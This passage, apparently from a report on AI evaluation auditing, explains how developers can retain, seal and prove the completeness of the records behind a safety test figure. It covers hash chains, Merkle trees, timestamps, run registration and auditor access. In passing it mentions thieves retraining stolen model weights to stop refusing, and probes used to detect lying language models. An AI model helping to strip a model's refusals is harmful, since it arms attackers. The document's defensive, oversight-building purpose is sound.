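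The best solution is to remove personal details before the test. If a developer removes them afterwards, the stored request no longer matches what the model received, and the digest in the manifest no longer matches the file. In that case, the developer could keep an edited copy for ordinary use and restrict access to the original until it is no longer needed.

Hazardous replies need more care because if any of the 30 compliant replies contains a working method for making a poison, it will probably still work in 2038. An auditor needs those 30 replies to check the grading, so it would be better to encrypt them and require two people to approve each access than to delete them and keep only the 930 refusals. For a few extremely dangerous replies, such as a credible route to a pandemic virus, deletion may be right even during the retention period. Before deleting them, the developer should have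 an independent expert grade them and sign the result.

Stored checkpoints could attract thieves. A retired model may still be capable enough to help an attacker, and a thief can retrain it to stop refusing. The risk is greater if the developer also kept a test version with its refusals removed. Under SB 315 and SB 53, large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, and an archived checkpoint needs the same protection. Because auditors seldom need it, the developer can store it encrypted and disconnected from any network, which isn't practical for a model in daily use. If a developer can't protect an old model this well, deleting the weights and keeping the transcripts is a reasonable compromise, since an auditor could still rescore the test from the transcripts.

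Trade secrets are a weaker reason to delete evidence early. System prompts and scaffolds can be valuable, but developers replace them quickly, so a secret from 2028 will be worth little to a competitor in 2035. Lawyers may also advise a company to delete early because opponents in a lawsuit can demand whatever it has kept. Early deletion protects the company but harms the people who relied on its figures, so this advice shouldn't shorten the retention period for safety evidence.

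### Legal holds, restricted archives and deletion records

A developer that deletes evidence on a schedule needs a way to suspend deletion for a *legal hold*, which is an instruction to keep everything relevant to a lawsuit or investigation that has begun or that the organisation can reasonably expect. If a company loses electronic evidence that it should have kept for a case in a US federal court, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

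Suppose a rejected applicant in the example threatens to sue over the recruitment tool. If the threat arrives in November 2028 and the provider starts a hold at once, all the logs since June still exist. If it arrives in February 2029, the logs from June and July are already gone.

Holds can conflict with privacy. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case between The New York Times and OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI, which normally erased such chats within 30 days, objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to keep saving new chats ended that September. A hold on test records would usually be much less intrusive, because most of the text comes from the developer and the model.

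An ordinary audit doesn't trigger a legal hold, since nobody is suing or investigating. But developers under the Illinois law know they will be audited every year, so they could adopt a similar rule themselves. When a developer publishes a safety figure, it would suspend deletion of the supporting evidence until the next audit has ended and the auditor has confirmed in writing that no questions are open.

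After an audit closes, most of the evidence can move to a restricted archive. The FDA's laboratory rules require an archive to be indexed, run by a named person, and open only to authorised staff. For AI tests, that person should not belong to the team that ran the test, and the archive should log who opened each file and why. Outsiders could also hold part of the archive. An escrow company, which keeps property for others under agreed conditions, could store encrypted copies and release them to a regulator if the developer shut down.

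When a period ends, the developer should leave a *deletion record* in place of the file. For the transcripts behind the 3.1%, with invented details, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | Transcripts of the final run of 9 March 2028; digest 92ea… |
| Deleted | 1 July 2038, all three copies |
| Rule | Ten years after release, and more than five years after reliance ended |
| Holds | None in force; legal team checked on 24 June |
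| Approved by | Head of records |
| Still held | Manifest, scores, calculation code |
| No longer possible | Rescoring |

An auditor in 2040 would need this record to distinguish routine deletion from a cover-up. The auditor could also use it to recompute the 3.1% and see why nobody can regrade the replies. If a file contains little except personal data, a digest that also depends on a secret key is safer than an ordinary one. With an ordinary digest, someone could, for example, calculate the digests of all possible phone numbers and find the one that matches.

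## How to prove that records are unaltered, complete and still held

In 2035, a developer that has followed its retention schedule will tell an auditor that it kept the evidence for the 3.1% figure. That statement can mean five different things, and any one of them can be false while the other four are true:

| Claim | How it could be false | Main method of proof |
|---|---|---|
| The files are unaltered | Someone changed eight compliance labels to refusals | Digests linked in a chain or tree |
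| They existed by a certain date | Staff wrote the protocol after seeing the scores | A timestamp from an outside party |
| None is missing | The developer ran the test five times and filed one run | Registration before each run, run numbers, billing records |
| The developer still holds them | Only the digests survive | Random requests for files |
| People can still read them | The developer lost the decryption key | Trial restorations |

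### Digests and hash chains

The manifest lists a digest for every file behind the 3.1%. SHA-256, a widely used digest function, produces 32-byte digests, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest as an existing one. To check a score file, the auditor recalculates its digest and compares it with the one in the manifest.

This helps only if the auditor has reason to trust the manifest. An employee can change eight of the 30 compliance labels to refusals, lowering the rate to 2.3%, and then put the new digest in the manifest.

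A *hash chain* stores the digest of each log entry in the next entry. Each digest covers the whole entry, including the digest stored in it. If someone later edits the first entry, its digest will no longer match the value in the second. Correcting that value changes the second entry's digest, which then no longer matches the value in the third, and so on to the end of the log.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that keeps such a chain for AI-assisted work. It logs six kinds of event, including source documents, model outputs and human sign-offs, and links each conclusion to the events it depends on. Nakrani tampered with 2,000 freshly made logs, 500 in each of four ways: editing a field, swapping two entries, deleting an entry or inserting a forged one. The library detected every change. As Nakrani says, this mainly confirms that the code works, because any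 correct hash chain would detect such changes. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, and verifying a log of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds, so the time required is no reason to do without a chain.

None of these tests rebuilt the whole chain after a change. Nakrani acknowledges that the library alone can't protect against someone who controls the storage and rebuilds it. At the recording speed Nakrani measured for the longest logs, software could rebuild 100,000 entries in about four seconds.

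A developer can also cut entries off the end of a log. If the last 50 entries record a bad run and the developer deletes them, the rest of the chain will still pass, because no later entry depends on them. Ojewale and colleagues, whose audit trail uses the same kind of chain, write that auditors can replay it to confirm that nobody has truncated the log. For the last entries, this is true only if someone else has a copy of the latest digest. An outside copy solves both problems. Nakrani leaves this for future work, and Ojewale and colleagues list it as an option.

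### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the final digest of a chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. With a million entries, that can be a lot of data for one transcript. A *Merkle tree* reduces the work by combining digests in pairs. With four transcripts, the developer would build it like this:

1. Calculate a digest for each transcript: d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄.
2. Join d₁ to d₂ and calculate the digest of the pair, d₁₂. Do the same with d₃ and d₄ to get d₃₄.
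3. Join d₁₂ to d₃₄ and calculate the digest of that pair. This is the *root*.

To prove that the third transcript belongs to the tree, the developer gives the auditor the transcript, d₄ and d₁₂. The auditor calculates d₃ from the transcript, combines it with d₄ to get d₃₄, and combines d₁₂ with d₃₄. If the result equals the root that the auditor noted years earlier, the transcript is unaltered.

Each level of the tree has half as many digests as the one below it, so a million records need 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The proof for one record contains one digest per level, which is 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For the 1,000 attempts behind the 3.1%, each proof needs ten digests. An auditor who keeps only the 32-byte root can later check any record in the tree.

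Trees also allow scheduled deletion. If the developer deletes a few extremely dangerous replies but keeps their digests, an auditor can still check all the remaining records against the original root.

### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature shows who vouched for a digest. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the evaluation lead signs the exclusion of the 40 failed calls, they will find it hard to deny the decision later. But the developer's signature doesn't establish a date, because someone could sign an altered file in May and date it 9 March.

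A *time-stamping authority* can supply the date. RFC 3161, *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), sets out the internet standard. The developer sends the authority a digest of the file. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the two together and returns them as a token. An auditor can later recalculate the digest from the file and check the authority's signature. The authority never receives the file, so a developer can time-stamp even dangerous transcripts without revealing their contents.

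An auditor who relies on a time-stamping service has to trust it not to issue a false date as a favour to a customer. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes methods designed to work even if the service colludes with a customer. One of them links the digests of all customers' files in a single chain. To back-date a file, the service would have to insert its digest among earlier entries, and the certificates that other customers already hold for those entries would no longer match the chain.

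The company Surety has used this idea since 1995, according to the Decentralized Thoughts blog post *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). Photographs in the post show Haber in 2018 pointing to the current digest in the New York Times. Surety would have to replace every surviving copy of the newspaper to rewrite the chain undetected. Haber and Stornetta note in a later summary, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, that the method depends on certain digests remaining available. A developer should therefore keep the published digests with its certificates.

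A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, but not when it was created. If the developer has the protocol time-stamped on 2 March and the transcripts on 9 March, it could still have run the test in February and written the protocol after seeing the results. The transcripts can rule this out only if they contain something that nobody could have known before 2 March. The random seed of the run can serve this purpose, as explained below.

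### Public logs

Under a scheme called Certificate Transparency, companies that issue security certificates for websites enter them in public logs. Each log's operator keeps a Merkle tree of the entries and regularly signs and publishes the root. Anyone can request proof that a certificate is in the tree, or that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An AI developer could enter the digests of its test records in a similar log.

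A dishonest operator could show one tree to the auditor and another to the regulator, and each tree would pass these checks on its own. To catch this, users can compare the roots they received, or independent witnesses can sign each root after checking it against earlier ones. Software for AI records doesn't always include these safeguards. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a program for logging AI policy decisions and states that the program has no public log service or witnesses.

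The operator may also have a stake in the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects customers' cloud logs with digests. Customers have to trust Amazon as the operator, which they can't do if their dispute is with Amazon. An AI developer that runs its own log server puts its auditor in the same position. The paper's system records its evidence on a blockchain, partly because timestamps and public logs also depend on a designated authority.

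A blockchain seems unnecessary for a safety figure. The developer can send the same 32-byte root to two time-stamping services and email it to the auditor, and would then have to corrupt both services and the auditor to change the date. *NovaFabric* (2026) takes a similar approach without a blockchain, sealing the full record of an agent's session with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. It keeps a separate log for each customer, which helps privacy but leaves fewer outsiders who might notice a rewritten log.

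Both papers also cite earlier work by Schneier and Kelsey on logs that an intruder can't rewrite. The logging machine changes its secret key after every entry and erases the old one, so an intruder who takes over the machine at 15:00 can't forge earlier entries without detection. The scheme doesn't protect an auditor from a dishonest developer, who could have kept a copy of the first key and used it to generate all the later ones.

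### Why old timestamps need renewal

In the earlier example, the developer keeps the transcripts from March 2028 until June 2038. A timestamp may not stay convincing for that long. If the authority's signing key leaks in 2035, whoever has it can produce tokens dated 2028, and an auditor can't tell these from genuine ones.

Digest functions also become easier to break over time. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same digest under SHA-1, a function that was once standard. They had to design both files together, so the attack didn't allow anyone to forge a match for an existing file made by someone else. It is still a problem in an audit, because the developer creates the files. If SHA-256 ever failed in the same way, a developer could prepare two score files with the same digest, have that digest time-stamped, and later present whichever file it preferred.

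To renew a timestamp, the developer uses a stronger function to calculate a new digest of the file and its old token together, then has that digest time-stamped. A renewal in 2033 proves that the file and the old token existed in 2033. If the old token was still reliable then, the developer can still prove the 2028 date after the old method fails. A developer that waits until 2036, a year after the key leaked, can prove only that the file existed in 2036.

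The developer can renew the token without reopening the file if only the signing key is about to expire, but if the digest function is weakening, it needs the file to calculate a new digest. It should therefore calculate a last digest with the strongest function available before it deletes a file.

### Runs that nobody logged

Digests and timestamps protect only records that exist. If the developer ran the 1,000 requests five times and logged only the run with the lowest rate, every digest and timestamp would still be valid.

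Choosing the lowest of several runs can change the figure noticeably. Suppose the model's long-run rate is 3.1% and one run has a standard error of 0.56 percentage points, the coin-toss value from earlier. For a bell curve, the lowest of five independent results is on average 1.16 standard errors below the mean:

3.1% − 1.16 × 0.56 points ≈ 2.5%.

The effect is smaller if all five runs use the same requests and only some of those are borderline. The earlier example of such a set had a standard error of 0.33 points, at which the lowest of the five runs would be 2.7% on average.

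Selecting which run to report is more serious when the true rate is close to a limit. Suppose the true rate is 5.5%, just above the 5% release limit. Under the coin-toss assumption, a single run with 960 replies has about a 23% chance of producing a rate below 5%. If the developer can make five runs and report the best, the chance of passing rises to about 73%.

To prevent this, the developer can *register* each run before it starts. Staff write a short entry with the run's number, its purpose, the digest of the checkpoint, the task set and the number of attempts, and they send a digest of the entry to an agreed outside log. Afterwards they add the result, or the reason the run failed. The developer may publish figures only from registered runs, and the auditor asks for the results of every registered run. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they began to refuse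 clinical trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling patients.

The same principle works within a run. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study that used language models as measuring instruments, the software made a log entry before and after every model call and recorded the number of retries. An interrupted run could resume only if its log exactly matched the beginning of a plan the researchers had fixed in advance. In such a log, a call that times out leaves an opening entry without a reply, even if staff resend the request.

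Consecutive run numbers make missing runs visible, as numbered cheques do for missing cheques in bookkeeping. If the auditor finds runs 1 to 13 and 15 to 17, the developer has to explain what happened to run 14. The numbers should come from a system that the evaluation team doesn't control, and the software should refuse to start a run without one. Otherwise the team could discard a bad run and reuse its number.

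The registration entry can also specify how the random seed will be chosen. NIST runs a public service that publishes a new random value every minute, so the developer could state in the entry that the seed will be the value published at 09:00 on 9 March. An auditor with access to the weights can then check the stored replies against that seed, using the token check described earlier. Replies that match could not have been drawn before the seed was published. The developer also can't draw several replies to a request and keep only a refusal, because only one seed is valid. This method requires software that ties the random numbers to each request, and the check must tolerate rounding differences.

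A team can still avoid all these controls by running the test outside the system. To find such runs, the auditor can compare the register with records that other people made for other reasons. If the developer used another company's model as the grader, that company's invoices are especially useful. Suppose the grader reads 800 tokens per reply, including its instructions, so a run of 960 replies uses 768,000 tokens. If the register lists one run for March but the invoice shows 3.8 million tokens, the developer paid to grade about five runs' worth of replies and has to account for the other four. There may be an innocent reason, such as grading the same replies again after a crash, but the developer should have records of that too.

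If the developer graded the replies with its own model, the auditor has to use job records from the developer's computers. These records work best for large tests. A thousand agent runs at 100 million tokens each would use 100 billion tokens, which should be easy to see in them. A thousand short requests might take a few minutes on one server, and a repeat of the test could easily go unnoticed among the developer's other work. Job records come from the developer, so they are weaker evidence than an outside invoice.

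Rerunning the test can't replace these records. If the reruns average a higher rate than the developer reported, the developer may have hidden other runs, or it may have run the test only once and got a low rate by chance.

### Checking that the developer still holds the files

A developer could delete every transcript, keep the digests, and still show the auditor a manifest with valid timestamps, so the auditor has to ask for the files to test whether the developer still holds them.

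The auditor can pick files at random and check each one against the root. The developer must not know the choice in advance. If a fraction f of the files is lost or damaged, each random request has a probability of 1 − f of returning a good file. The chance that c requests find at least one loss is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^c.

If 1% of the files are missing, 300 requests have about a 95% chance of revealing the loss, and 459 have about a 99% chance. The number of requests needed depends on the share of files missing, not on the size of the archive, so 459 are enough for 100,000 files or ten million.

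For the 3.1% figure, the auditor should ask for all the transcripts rather than a sample, since they total only about 15 megabytes. Sampling is more useful for large agent tests. If each transcript is 400 megabytes, a sample of 300 comes to 120 gigabytes, so the developer should build the tree from smaller blocks. With one-megabyte blocks, 300 requests return only 300 megabytes.

Random requests are very unlikely to reveal a small, deliberate deletion. If the developer removed one embarrassing transcript out of a million, 459 random requests would have less than a 0.05% chance of including it. The auditor should request the most important files by name, such as those for the 30 compliant replies and the 40 failed calls, and sample the rest.

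Juels and Kaliski's *PORs* (2007) introduced *proofs of retrievability*, which deal with small losses by combining random checks with an error-correcting code. The code adds redundant blocks so that the owner can calculate missing blocks from the rest. Suppose it can restore the archive from any 90% of its blocks, which takes about 11% more storage. Losing a single block then does no harm, and the auditor has to rule out only losses above 10%. The auditor has a 99% chance of detecting a loss that large with 44 random requests.

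In Juels and Kaliski's scheme, the owner of a file encrypts it and hides random check values, called sentinels, among its blocks before giving it to a storage company. Later the owner asks for the blocks at some of the sentinels' positions. The company can't tell sentinels from data, so if it has deleted a large part of the file, it has almost certainly lost some sentinels. Each sentinel works only once, because the request reveals its position. In an audit, the developer both creates and stores the files, so an auditor or custodian would have to insert the sentinels. Checking random blocks against a Merkle root needs no sentinels, but someone must check once that the redundant blocks are correct.

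An auditor who has access to the complete archive once, for example during a yearly audit, can prepare a stricter test. The auditor picks a secret random number, calculates the digest of that number followed by the whole archive, and keeps only the number and the digest. Later, the auditor reveals the number and asks the developer for the matching digest, which the developer can't calculate if even one byte is missing. The number must come before the archive in the calculation. If it came last, the developer could process the archive once, save the intermediate state and delete the files. Forty prepared tests, enough for one every three months for ten years, would take up less than three kilobytes.

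Records can also disappear moments after they are created, because a program may report an entry as saved while it is still in temporary memory, where a power failure would erase it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* addresses this problem for logs of AI policy decisions. Its program issues receipts for recorded decisions, and the paper measures what happens between acknowledging a decision and recovering it. Test logs need similar care because crashes and failed calls often coincide, so the entries most at risk may be the ones that explain an exclusion.

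### Checking that people can read the files

A file can match its digest and still be useless if the developer has lost the decryption key or the only program that opens the file no longer runs. Encrypted archives are particularly at risk because their digests still match after the key is lost.

The best test is a yearly trial restoration, in which someone outside the evaluation team copies the files for a few figures to a clean computer, decrypts a sample of the restricted replies, opens the transcripts and recomputes each figure. Plain text files are likely to cause the least trouble. If the developer has to convert files to a new format, it should keep the originals and record which program it used, because the converted files will have new digests. The auditor can then repeat the conversion on the originals and compare the results.

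### Write-once storage, audit trails and custodians

Cryptography can show that a file has changed, but it can't bring back the original. US securities law has long had rules for preserving originals. Rule 17a-4(f) covers electronic records kept by broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. After 1997 the rule required a format that nobody can overwrite or erase, known as write once, read many (WORM). The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* compares it to burning a CD.

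Since 2023, amendments in the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) have also allowed firms to keep records in an ordinary, editable system, as long as it maintains a complete audit trail. According to the current text in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (FINRA oversees US brokers), the trail must include every change and deletion, its date and time, and the identity of anyone responsible. It must also allow the firm to re-create the original record.

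Either kind of system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, and must have a backup or similar protection. The firm must also be able to produce records in human-readable form and in a reasonably usable electronic format. This covers the last of the five claims, which digests don't address.

Brokers had complained that write-once systems were expensive and held static snapshots that nobody used in daily business. The SEC acknowledged in the Federal Register (2022) that its staff seldom asked for the write-once copies, except when they suspected that someone had altered a record. An auditor of a safety figure needs protection in that situation. The transcripts of a finished test never need updating, so the developer gains little from being able to edit them. Write-once storage is therefore better for test evidence, while an audit trail suits documents that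 staff revise, such as grading instructions.

Several commenters wanted a looser rule that required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because "appropriate" doesn't specify an outcome, whereas a firm can test whether it can produce the original of a changed record. The SEC's approach is a good model for AI rules, which could require a developer to produce the original transcripts on request.

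AI rules should not copy the SEC's treatment of drafts. The SEC dropped a proposed requirement to preserve interim versions, so the audit trail covers only the final records that other rules require. A developer could use such a rule, like the exemption for drafts in ISA 230, to discard abandoned runs.

The SEC also requires outside companies that hold a broker's records to promise in writing that they will let its examiners see the records and will supply copies promptly. Cloud companies objected that they couldn't promise this, since their customers control the records. The SEC now accepts a weaker promise from them, to help examiners as far as they can and not to obstruct them, but only if the broker can reach its records without the cloud company's help. The promise also extends to a trustee who winds up a failed broker, and a similar provision would be useful for AI developers too. The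 broker stays responsible for its records even if another company holds them.

| Method | What it achieves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Nobody can change a stored record until the retention period ends | The developer stores a false record, or destroys the hardware |
| Audit-trail system | An auditor can see changes and recover the original | An administrator edits both the record and the trail |
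| Cloud storage that the developer controls | Records survive a fire at the developer's offices | The developer deletes or replaces them |
| Independent custodian | The developer can't alter or delete the custodian's copy | The custodian colludes, loses the copy or suffers a theft |

An independent custodian offers the best protection against the developer, but only if it receives its copy soon after the run and the developer can't delete it. For ordinary transcripts, giving a custodian a full copy is worth the small cost. For the most dangerous replies, a second copy also increases the risk of theft. The developer could give the custodian only the root for those replies, which protects against alteration but not loss.

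### False records with valid seals

With all these methods, a developer can seal false data as easily as true data. Nakrani says that *AuditWeave* assumes honest recording and can't verify whether the records are true. An employee who invented 960 replies on 9 March could have them time-stamped that evening and send them to a custodian. Ten years later, every digest would match and every random request would succeed.

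Seals rule out only changes made after sealing, so the developer needs to apply them early. If it seals everything on 16 March, when it decides on the release, staff have had five days since grading to remove awkward replies. It would do better to seal the protocol on 2 March, the transcripts within minutes of the run on 9 March, the exclusions on 10 March before grading, and the scores as soon as the grader finishes on 11 March. Staff who dislike the 3.1% then can't change the replies or the exclusion rule without detection, because they would have had to falsify those records before they knew the score. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) makes a similar point about the FRONTIER Act, warning that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification.

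Some fraud happens before the records are first sealed, so to find it an auditor has to compare the sealed records with evidence from elsewhere. For example, if someone invented 960 replies, no computer will have run the test and, if another company's model supposedly did the grading, the invoice will show no charge for it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes such comparisons for AI that helps assess grant applications. The AI runs in protected hardware of the kind that Schnabl and colleagues used for benchmarks. An outsider can check the hardware's signature and confirm that it loaded the approved model, instructions and prompt. The outsider then compares the digest of the evaluated application with the original in the agency's own submission system, and confirms that the output is unchanged and that its timestamp predates any dispute.

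An auditor who has only sealed files from ordinary computers can say that nobody has changed them since 9 March, but needs independent evidence, such as a token check or invoices, to say where they came from.

Even honest, unaltered records can describe a poor measurement. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* made each finished run's files unchangeable and recalculated their digests to check for alterations. It found no engineering defect in the records of either of its two preregistered campaigns, but the measurements in both failed the reliability threshold set in advance.

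## Checking records that cannot leave the developer

An auditor may be allowed to read all 960 replies behind the 3.1% figure but not to take any of them away. The Illinois General Assembly lets large developers restrict auditors' "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and require auditors to work on the premises, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. California's AB 1405, as Mondaq summarises it, requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years.

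If a developer forbids copies and notes, an auditor working under both laws may have little more than a conclusion to keep. Illinois legislators evidently expected auditors to have their own papers, since they exempted auditors' work papers and notes that reach state officials from public-records requests. They also require the audit report to describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, which would be difficult to write from memory. However, they do not specify a minimum amount of material that an auditor may always take away.

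### What the auditor's file can contain

Financial auditors don't copy everything they inspect. Under the PCAOB's AS 1215, they must identify the items they inspected, and they need abstracts or copies only for significant contracts and agreements. An AI auditor could work in a similar way. The developer would keep the sealed evidence, and the auditor would keep its digests, an index and a record of the checks. For the 3.1%, with invented details, the file might contain:

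| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restrictions | No copies of replies or system prompt; notes allowed after a security review |
| Index | The developer's manifest, with the digest of every file |
| Items inspected | All 960 replies and the error log, by request number |
| Recomputation | 30 / 960 = 3.1%, from the developer's score file |
| Rescoring | The auditor's own label for each request number; 37 / 960 = 3.9% |
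| Disputed replies | 17 request numbers, each with a reason such as "gives three of five steps, then stops" |
| Not seen | Logs of the server that ran the model |
| Future access | The developer will produce the files for a later reviewer until March 2039 |

This file would be of little use to a poisoner or a competitor. If a second auditor questions the figure in 2033, the developer can produce the transcripts, and the auditor can use the digests to check whether they are the same ones, then go straight to the 17 disputed replies.

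The arrangement fails if the developer loses the files, closes down or refuses to cooperate. The second auditor can still recompute the 3.9% figure from the first auditor's labels, but can't check whether those labels were right. Under the experienced-auditor test, an experienced auditor could learn from the file what the first auditor did, but could not examine the evidence for the hardest judgements.

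The auditor should also calculate the digests personally, with software that the developer doesn't control, because a dishonest program on the developer's computer could display one file and calculate the digest of another. The date in the last row matters too. In the earlier example, the developer could delete the transcripts in June 2038, but the auditor's ten years run until March 2039. Without a promise to keep the transcripts for those last nine months, the auditor could be left with digests of files that no longer exist.

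### What each form of access allows

| Form of access | What a reviewer can recreate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The division, if the developer gives both counts | No way to check the counts |
| Sample of transcripts | The grading of those replies | Rare events may be missing from the sample |
| Reading on site | Tracing, recomputation and rescoring, if time and tools allow | Little evidence remains for a later reviewer |
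| Queries that the developer runs | Recomputation, and rescoring with the reviewer's grader | The developer controls the run |
| Working inside the company | Potentially everything, including a rerun | Dependence on the developer |

Reviewers often get documents and answers to their questions, which is more than a summary but less than the full records. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written replies to its questions, and interviews with key employees. A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), also drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on five passages left out of the public report. Such material helps a reviewer judge an argument, but an interview can't show that 30 was the right count. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, and an auditor's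 file should do the same. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how restrictive the terms of an on-site review can be. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. At one item a minute, three people could read only about an eighth of the agents' messages and files in that time. At the same rate, one person could read the 960 replies behind the 3.1% in about 16 hours, so lack of time is a weak reason for not reading them all.

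A developer can also run a reviewer's queries and hand over only the results. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received aggregate findings from Anthropic. For a safety figure, the auditor could send a script that counts the labels and a grader that scores the replies again. The auditor would have to trust the developer to run both unchanged on the complete files. Planting replies with known labels among the 960 would help check this, provided the developer couldn't tell which they were.

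When outsiders run their own tests, the developer may be the one without the records. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes a commitment that developers will not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that it retains no data under the settings used for external evaluations. These restrictions stop a developer from training its next model on the test, but they may leave the evaluator with the only transcripts. If the evaluator deletes them for security reasons, its own figure could become impossible to check.

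### What five samples reveal

In the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask signatories to give the EU AI Office "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must also provide any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and a sufficiently large random sample if the office later asks for one.

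Suppose the developer draws five of the 960 replies at random. The chance that none of them is among the 30 compliant ones is

(930/960) × (929/959) × (928/958) × (927/957) × (926/956) ≈ 0.853.

The sample therefore has only a 14.7% chance of containing a compliant reply. The office would need 90 random replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliant reply. Five refusals are also weak evidence about the compliance rate, because a model that complied with 45% of requests would produce five refusals about one time in 20.

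Five samples can reveal faults that affect much of a test. If the length limit had cut off half the replies, the office would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one truncated reply. It could also notice that the requests were crude, or that the system prompt told the model to refuse.

To check the 3.1%, the office should ask for all 30 compliant replies and a random sample of the other 930. The second grader in the earlier example found 12 overlooked cases among those 930, and a sample of about 205 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The developer should send the digests first and then let the office choose the request numbers, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the sample was random. Secrecy is a weak reason to stop at five, because signatories already have to give the office their unredacted reports, except where national security law requires redactions.

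### How much access an auditor needs

The four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues link an auditor's access to the confidence that the auditor can claim. They apply to audits of whole companies. The third column of this table applies them to the 3.1%:

| Level | Access | What the auditor might say about the 3.1% | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions; some internal documents | "Our own test found nothing that clearly contradicts it" | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
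| Moderate | Months; samples of test logs, decision records, staff interviews | "We repeated this test and the result was consistent" | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years; full access to models, detailed logs and computing records | "We traced it to complete records and found no large undisclosed runs" | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | "We found no hidden runs, even small ones" | Unknown methods of evasion |

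Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level as a minimum for frontier AI and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought the high level might be ready in early 2027 and the very high level in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

A moderate audit might still not cover the 3.1%, because the auditor repeats only a sample of the company's tests. The levels also describe what an auditor can see during the audit, so a reader can't infer from them what will remain in the auditor's file afterwards.

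Brundage and colleagues also say auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. For example, if the developer won't show the error log for the 40 failed calls, the auditor can report the worst case of 7.0%, which gives the developer a reason to produce the log.

Auditors don't always gain the most by using their bargaining power to get more access to the model. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three tasks. For each task, they varied the probe's level of access to the audited model's internals, its number of queries, and its size. Extra queries and larger probes helped more than extra access in estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had reported the model's response to a different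 input. In detecting lies by four large language models, only access to the first hidden layer that the auditor could see was crucial.

The 3.1% is an average, so the first of these results suggests that an auditor who wants the model's current compliance rate should ask for more queries before asking for the weights. An auditor who suspects that someone swapped the replies needs to see inside the model. These are rough analogies, since the first two experiments used small artificial classifiers. The three resources also don't include access to old records. Ten thousand new queries would give a precise current rate but would not show where the 30 and the 960 came from.

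### Evaluators inside the company

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By October 2026, six METR researchers had office space and company laptops at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with the researchers as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

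METR is the only evaluator with this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

An embedded evaluator could do most of what a reconstruction requires, such as opening the job records to look for unreported runs, asking the person who approved the exclusions why they did so, and reading the team's messages from that week. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are useless without guidance. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko also quotes Chiodo's main worry, that auditors who share a company's offices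 and social life will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

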